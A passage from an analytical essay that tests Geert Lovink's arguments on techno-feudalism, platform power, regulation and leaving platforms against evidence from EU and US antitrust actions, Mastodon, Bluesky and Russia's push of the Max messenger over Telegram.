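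Morozov and Durand resumed the argument in 2025. Morozov pointed out that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to put $320 billion into AI infrastructure that year and were fighting price wars, as capitalists do. Durand replied in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025) that feudal lords also tried to outdo one another, with fortifications and wars. He argued that the digital tribute gives other firms less reason to invest, and noted that net private investment in Europe and the United States collapsed after 2008 and has not recovered.

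Durand's figures show stagnation, but they don't show that platform tolls caused it. The fall in investment he charted in 2022 starts in the 1970s, and the productivity slowdown he dates to the mid-1990s began before Google existed. He grants that finance, inequality and government policy also play a part. The power to squeeze suppliers also predates the platforms. American Affairs' *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism* compares them with supermarkets, whose buying power French farmers were protesting against in the 1960s.

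By 2025 Lovink was using the term "techno-feudalism" freely. His book *Platform Brutality* has a chapter on the debate about it, and the Institute of Network Cultures' publication notice, *Out Now*, presents techno-feudalism as the political economy of Big Tech without any of his earlier reservations. In an interview with Enrico de Angelis (2026), he speaks of "techno-fascism, aka techno-feudalism". The two terms do not fit together well, since feudalism suggests a weak state and fascism a very strong one. His account of monopoly also works without either term, because a company can spend heavily to beat its competitors, as Morozov says, and still charge a toll to everyone who depends on it.

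### From profile to expulsion

Lovink's talk of fascism has more to do with what governments can do with the data than with rent. *Platform Brutality* takes its title from the work of the Cameroonian political theorist Achille Mbembe. The book argues that social media used to distract people and now wounds them, mostly remotely and in ways that are hard to see. In the interview with de Angelis, Lovink describes a "sliding scale of violence". It begins with creating a profile, then moves to classifying people by nationality, race, face or fingerprints, sorting them into groups and isolating the groups. At the far end are expulsion, extradition and even extermination.

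Lovink's mother smuggled resistance newspapers by bicycle as a teenager in Nazi-occupied Breda, and he grew up learning that people should fight registration, identity cards and central databases. He regrets that his generation of internet pioneers let profiles and real names replace pseudonyms.

The argument is that a company collects data to sell advertising, the data make a group identifiable, and an authority that wants to act against the group can use the data that already identify its members. Nobody needs to have planned this use when the company began collecting the data. This is a good reason to worry about large databases under any government. But it doesn't show that one step leads to the next, because an advertiser and a deportation officer want different things, and the officer needs legal powers that no platform has.

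Lovink's best evidence is a report by the technology news site 404 Media. In the passage he quotes, Google hosts an app that uses facial recognition to identify immigrants and tells local police whether to contact ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Google was also removing apps that warned communities about ICE officials. In this case, Google's control over which apps people could install affected who was exposed to deportation. But the passage does not show that Google's advertising profiles supplied the faces or names, so it supports the claim about Google's control over apps but not the full path from profiling to expulsion.

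Durand comes closer to showing the missing link. He cites 2025 *New York Times* reports on the Trump administration's plans to merge government data and its use of Palantir, a data-analysis company, to compile information on Americans. He concludes that companies like Palantir are gaining control of combined government and private data. His evidence shows a capacity to use such data, but Lovink goes further by claiming that social media databases are "immediately at the disposal" of authoritarian forces.

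Much of what Lovink says about hidden exclusion is conjecture. He imagines someone who fails to get a home loan, a visa or a job and never learns that a system screened them out, but he gives no actual case. It would be difficult to find one by asking the people affected, since by his description they don't know it happened. A researcher would have to submit matched applications that differ in one respect and compare the answers. Lovink also says randomness is often part of the exclusion, which complicates his scale, because a system that turns people away at random isn't selecting a group.

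### AI in 2026

Lovink told Çolak that AI repeats the solutionism of earlier technology, since people now present it as the answer to every problem. In his account, AI had little effect on internet culture until 2021–22, when data centres with enough Nvidia chips began operating and ChatGPT began to draw people away from search engines. He thinks the current contest depends more on "chips and scale" and a fight over revenue models, such as metering customers' use, than on better software. The industry already has few players and astronomical costs, and it stands for centralisation in China as well as in the United States.

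The investment plans that Morozov cited for 2025 fit this description. Unlike in Lovink's older mechanism, however, the four companies were established giants that already had customers, not start-ups living on venture capital. Durand quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, who said Google could reach consumers and companies "at that scale" because it controlled the full stack, the layers of technology from data centres up to apps.

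The price wars are harder to interpret. They suggest real competition, because a company that could charge a toll would have no reason to cut its prices. But they also fit Lovink's account of monopoly, which includes a period when companies lose money to win users. Prices that stayed low after the weaker firms had gone would count against his account. So would models that anyone can download, if customers could run them well enough elsewhere to avoid paying the largest companies. He could reply that those customers would still have to pay for the chips.

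Lovink dismisses software too quickly. In the same interview he says that AI has spread to automated software production and is eliminating middle-management jobs. Companies buy the chips because the models that run on them can do this work, and a better model can do more of it.

Lovink also calls the AI boom a bubble and says that nobody knows what will remain when it bursts. His uncertainty is about the business model, since he regards the automation itself as predictable. A fall in AI shares would show that investors had paid too much, not that the systems don't work. It might not reduce the power of the largest companies either. In Lovink's history of the dotcom crash, Big Tech grew out of the cable that failed speculators left behind, and after an AI crash the firms with the most cash could buy data centres cheaply.

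Lovink looks to the war in Ukraine for a way out of centralisation. He says that a large data centre can be bombed in a minute, and that Ukrainian artists, designers and programmers spent four years turning the drone from an insignificant consumer product into something that mattered. He takes this as a reminder that technology can also become "tactical and smaller".

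## Regulate, leave or build: Lovink's changing answer, 2018–2026

Lovink had recommended that people organise in small groups before he admired small forms in drones. In *Organisation after Social Media* (2018), he and Ned Rossiter wanted organised networks to replace the loose contacts of the platforms. These networks are small groups built on strong ties between people who know and rely on one another, rather than weak ties between acquaintances. In a hypothetical case, tenants fighting a rent increase would need a list of members, a shared document and a way to make decisions. They would not need followers or a feed, and they could close the group once they had won.

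The tenants may still have trouble finding neighbours they have never met. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that news passes from one social circle to another through weak ties, because close friends mostly know the same things. A group made only of strong ties can plan well but struggle to recruit, and it may end up advertising its meetings on Facebook. Lovink admits in the interview with de Angelis that tactical media, the quick guerrilla-style interventions he has promoted since the 1990s, similarly make it hard for resistance to grow.

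### Across the layers

By 2020 Lovink wanted activists to deal with the whole internet, which engineers describe as a stack of layers, each relying on the one below. When someone sends a photograph, cables carry the signal, protocols address and deliver the data, and an app displays the picture. The app's developers need to know very little about the cables. Niels ten Oever, an internet governance researcher in Amsterdam, told Lovink that the stack had always been a story that kept engineers in their own layer and out of trouble.

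Stacktivism is Lovink's proposal for activism that works across all these layers. It would bring together interface designers, programmers, people who run neighbourhood Wi-Fi and people who follow bodies such as ICANN, which coordinates domain names, and the IETF, which writes technical standards. Lovink adapted the idea from *The Stack* (2016) by the design theorist Benjamin Bratton, who extended the engineers' model to the planet, with layers called Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User. Lovink liked the ambition of Bratton's model but thought it lacked a layer for society and a place for the user as a citizen. Some artists and hacktivists had therefore proposed a "public stack", a name that came from a workshop held by the Amsterdam organisation Waag in June 2018.

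Lovink wants a public internet that is decentralised and federated, meaning that independent services exchange messages through a common protocol. E-mail already works this way. People who change e-mail provider can still write to everyone they know, whereas people who leave Instagram lose their contacts there. Federation would therefore help people who dislike a platform but stay only because their friends are on it.

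It would not necessarily spread power more evenly. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at the French research council CNRS, warned Lovink that people too readily expect decentralised protocols to produce decentralised politics and economics. She quoted the computer scientist Phil Agre: "Architecture is politics, but should not be understood as a substitute for politics". E-mail supports her warning, since anyone may run a mail server, yet many people leave the job to Google or Microsoft. Lovink prints the warning in full but largely leaves it unanswered. He wants a digital commons with collective forms of money, but he doesn't explain who would pay for the data centres or how activists would outvote the companies' engineers in a standards body.

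### Three answers at once

In the introduction to *Stuck on the Platform* (2022), Lovink writes that people had wanted to use the pandemic "to reset and move on" but had failed, and he borrows the first of Alcoholics Anonymous's twelve steps, the admission of powerlessness. The book nevertheless calls for large remedies: a collective exit, the break-up of monopolies, public infrastructure and the removal of corporations from the bodies that govern the internet.

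Kolpinets quotes some of the smaller strategies. Users can replace one product at a time, for instance with a Fairphone or the search engine DuckDuckGo. They can also stop worrying about platforms and build an alternative around Mastodon (a federated social network), Signal, Telegram and independent websites. Another strategy, "offline matters", concerns how people organise away from the screen. In 2022 Lovink wanted regulation as well as leaving platforms and building alternatives. In the headline of a Dutch interview from that October, listed on the publisher's page for the book, he says that a regulated social media platform should be as generally available as drinking water.

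By 2025 Lovink had dropped regulation, at least according to the publisher's description of *Platform Brutality*, which rejects "pacification or regulation" in favour of "the dismantling of the platform principle itself". The description does not define that principle. If it means that one owner sets the terms on which everyone else must meet, ending it goes further than a break-up, because splitting Meta into three companies would leave three platforms. State-owned platforms would have to go too, including, on a strict reading, the one that was to be like drinking water.

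It is hard to see who could dismantle anything on this scale without the law. Lovink complained to Çolak in July 2026 that policy mainly meant "policing teenagers" instead of regulating platforms, let alone building alternatives. The two positions are compatible if he thinks regulation is better than policing the young but falls short of what he wants, though he never says so. Policing teenagers and regulating platforms can also overlap. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, restricts teenagers but makes the companies responsible for enforcing it and liable for the fines.

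### Putting the phone away

Lovink has little faith in people leaving platforms individually. He told de Angelis that offline weekends, awareness campaigns and apps that block other apps had made no noticeable difference, and that making people feel guilty achieves nothing. He thinks billions of users would have to leave together, and he expects this only in "a period of shock".

One of his own examples suggests that a shock can instead make people fight for the platforms. He mentions young people in "Tibet and other places" who revolted because a government had cut off their apps and who wanted them back. He presumably means Nepal, where a ban on 26 platforms in September 2025 helped set off the protests that brought down the government.

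Until the exodus comes, Lovink recommends treating technology as a tool: "Use it—and then put it away." In 2020 he had written that "we've left the era of technology-as-tool far behind us". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the first is a recommendation and the second a description. But he based the 2020 claim on the argument that feedback machines now suppress people's desires without their noticing. If that is right, deciding to put the phone away comes too late to help much. The decision also isn't always the user's, since a food courier who puts the app away during a shift loses orders and perhaps his score.

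Lovink told Çolak that decentralised and federated systems could still be worthy goals, but that he would now concentrate on "cultivating cultural disdain towards platforms and AI". He called the return to tools an easy task compared with climate change or economic inequality. But in 2016 he argued that users see through the platforms and carry on scrolling, which suggests the task is harder than he says. If that knowledge doesn't stop them, disdain probably won't either. Disdain might still work more slowly, by putting off people who have not yet acquired the habit. Smoking lost much of its glamour over several decades, though regulation helped, in the form of taxes and smoking bans.

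The third proposal of 2026 is to separate finance from technology, because Lovink expects that a European service without venture capital "will remain niche and go nowhere". Taking that money away from everyone would let all newcomers grow at the same pace. It would not weaken dominant companies such as Google and Meta, which pay for their expansion out of their own revenue and no longer need venture capital. On its own, it might even protect them from the next well-funded challenger. Governments would have to impose both this separation and the break-ups Lovink asked for in 2022.

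Lovink supports Eurostack, a plan associated with the Italian innovation economist Francesca Bria for European technology at every layer from chips and data centres to apps. He recommended it to de Angelis because it shows how the layers depend on one another. Eight months later he expected European services without venture capital to stay small. These views are compatible if public money replaces venture capital, roughly as Eurostack proposes. In *EuroStack* (2025), a report for the Bertelsmann foundation, Bria and colleagues put the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. The four American companies in Morozov's figures had planned to spend roughly as much on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

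In 2020, Lovink raised another worry about such plans, writing that "open standards and protectionism do not go together". A European stack could use open protocols and still favour European suppliers, but he has not said when that preference would become protectionism.

### What regulation has changed

The European Union's Digital Markets Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate platforms as platforms. Since March 2024 it has imposed duties on the largest of them, which it calls gatekeepers. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million because its App Store rules kept developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making users either pay or let the company combine their personal data for advertising. Each fine equaled about half a day of the company's worldwide revenue.

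The law's duties matter more than its fines. One requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with smaller services that ask for it, which is close to what Lovink means by protocols. In November 2025 Meta announced that Europeans could use WhatsApp to write to people on BirdyChat and Haiket, two little-known apps. The law had made it possible for competitors to connect their users with people on WhatsApp, but few had done so.

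Two American antitrust cases ended in 2025 without the break-ups Lovink wants. In September Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, refused to make it sell the Chrome browser. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. In November the Federal Trade Commission lost its case against Meta, in which it had sought to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook.

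By the end of 2025, regulation had changed the terms on which platforms deal with others, but not their size or ownership. This supports Lovink's impatience with regulation but not a rejection of it in principle. The same American antitrust law led to the break-up of AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984. Judge Mehta's data-sharing order could also matter a good deal if a search engine improves as more people use it, since the order gives competitors part of that advantage.

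### Growing without venture capital

Mastodon and Bluesky are the obvious comparison, since both let people post short messages, as Twitter did, and both use open protocols. Mastodon, which began in Germany in 2016, relies mainly on donations and grants. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Mastodon grew within weeks from about 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million, but by 2025 it had fallen back below one million. Bluesky began as a project inside Twitter and raised $8 million from investors in 2023 and $15 million in 2024. By autumn 2025 it had 40 million registered accounts. That count includes people who never came back, so the gap in active users was smaller than these figures suggest, but Bluesky was clearly larger.

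The comparison fits Lovink's prediction but doesn't prove that money made the difference. Bluesky's funding was small for the industry, and Bluesky was also easier to join because newcomers to Mastodon had to choose a server first. Much of Bluesky's growth came in two bursts, when Brazil blocked Musk's network in the late summer of 2024 and after the American election that November. These bursts, and Mastodon's in 2022, are better evidence for Lovink's idea that people leave together after a shock. But they involved a small minority of users, and most of the people who joined Mastodon did not stay.

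Threads, Meta's imitation of Twitter, grew far larger than both. It opened in July 2023 to anyone with an Instagram account and had more than 400 million monthly users two years later. It needed no venture capital because Meta already had the money and, more importantly, the users.

Signal, which Lovink recommends, is a partial exception to his rule. A non-profit foundation runs it, it has no venture investors, and tens of millions of people use it. But Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, put in $50 million in 2018 after selling his company to Facebook. A service can evidently do without venture capital if somebody else pays, so Lovink's rule is about money in general. Public funding is therefore more important than his remarks about a European niche suggest.

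### The Russian exodus

Kolpinets uses the case of Telegram to argue against Lovink. In March 2022 Russia declared Meta extremist and blocked Facebook and Instagram, which people could then reach only through a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. According to figures she cites from the mobile operator MTS, Instagram's monthly users fell by 35 per cent and Facebook's by 77 per cent. Telegram reached 82.3 million people in October 2023, 15 per cent more than a year earlier and 62 per cent more than in October 2021. These percentages imply that it had about 51 million users before the block and 72 million seven months after it, so most of the growth had happened by then.

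Kolpinets thinks Telegram had largely become the alternative Lovink was asking for. It did not rank posts by algorithm, and it had carried no built-in advertising until shortly before she wrote. Small groups of the kind he favours used it alongside activists, hobby channels and state media. She asked him about Telegram at the Moscow launch of his book, which he attended by video. He described it as a messenger like WhatsApp and said he belonged to a few artists' groups on it.

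He had missed a great deal, but her example also supports him in two ways. People moved in large numbers only after a shock, and roughly two-thirds of Instagram's Russian users stayed even though they now needed a VPN, which suggests that leaving is hard. The migration was still a poor model for the exit he called for, because the state forced it and people went to another platform, Telegram. Its founder, Pavel Durov, who paid for its early years himself, controlled the service and could change its terms.

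The Russian state soon turned on Telegram as well. It first blocked calls on the app and tested complete shutdowns in some regions, according to Carnegie Politika (2026), which put the number of users at almost 96 million. On 10 February 2026 the internet regulator announced that it was slowing the service, as Dawn reported in *Moscow chokes Telegram as it pushes rival app* (2026). By June, Russians were using VPNs and several phones to reach Telegram and WhatsApp, according to a Reuters report that Ynetnews published as *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026). In July the security service FSB charged Durov in absentia in a case about aiding terrorism, according to Kommersant's overview of the claims against Telegram (2026).

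The state wanted people to use Max, a messenger from the Russian company VK. *Russia: Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day* reports that the government said new phones should come with Max installed, schools and universities had to move their communications there, and officials threatened housing associations with heavy fines if they did not switch. It also reports that some users could not open the state services portal without the app. In July 2026 the big mobile carriers stopped charging for the data Max uses, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

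It partly worked. Max had 86.2 million monthly users in June 2026 and Telegram had 75.7 million, according to figures from the research company Mediascope reported by Proskura (2026) for the news site KazanFirst. The gap in daily users was wider, at 69 million to 35.4 million. A year earlier Telegram had reached 55.3 per cent of Russians over the age of 12 on an average day. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), in an article on Telegram's advertisers, now puts that share at 28.7 per cent. Advertisers stayed on Telegram and placed slightly more posts than in 2025.

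Digital Budget's figures contradict this decline. The firm counts people who use an app on Android phones, and CNews reported in October 2026 that its count for Telegram rose from 91 million monthly users in September 2025 to 114 million a year later. That is a high number for a country of about 146 million people, some of whom have iPhones, and it may include people with several phones more than once. Telegram may have kept most of its users while they opened it less often, which would also explain why its daily audience fell so much faster than its monthly one in Mediascope's figures.

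Max's success is awkward for Lovink's theory. It became a mass service with government backing instead of venture capital, so his rule about the niche does not hold where a state can compel people to join. Max is also the kind of state-controlled system he has always opposed. In 2020 he summed up his position as "Ni Zuckerberg, ni Xi Jinping" (neither Zuckerberg nor Xi Jinping). Even the Russian state did not control every layer Max depended on. Apple and then Google removed it from their app stores in June and July 2026, though it remained the most widely used messenger in the country. A parent whose child's school sends its messages through Max can hardly put the tool away.
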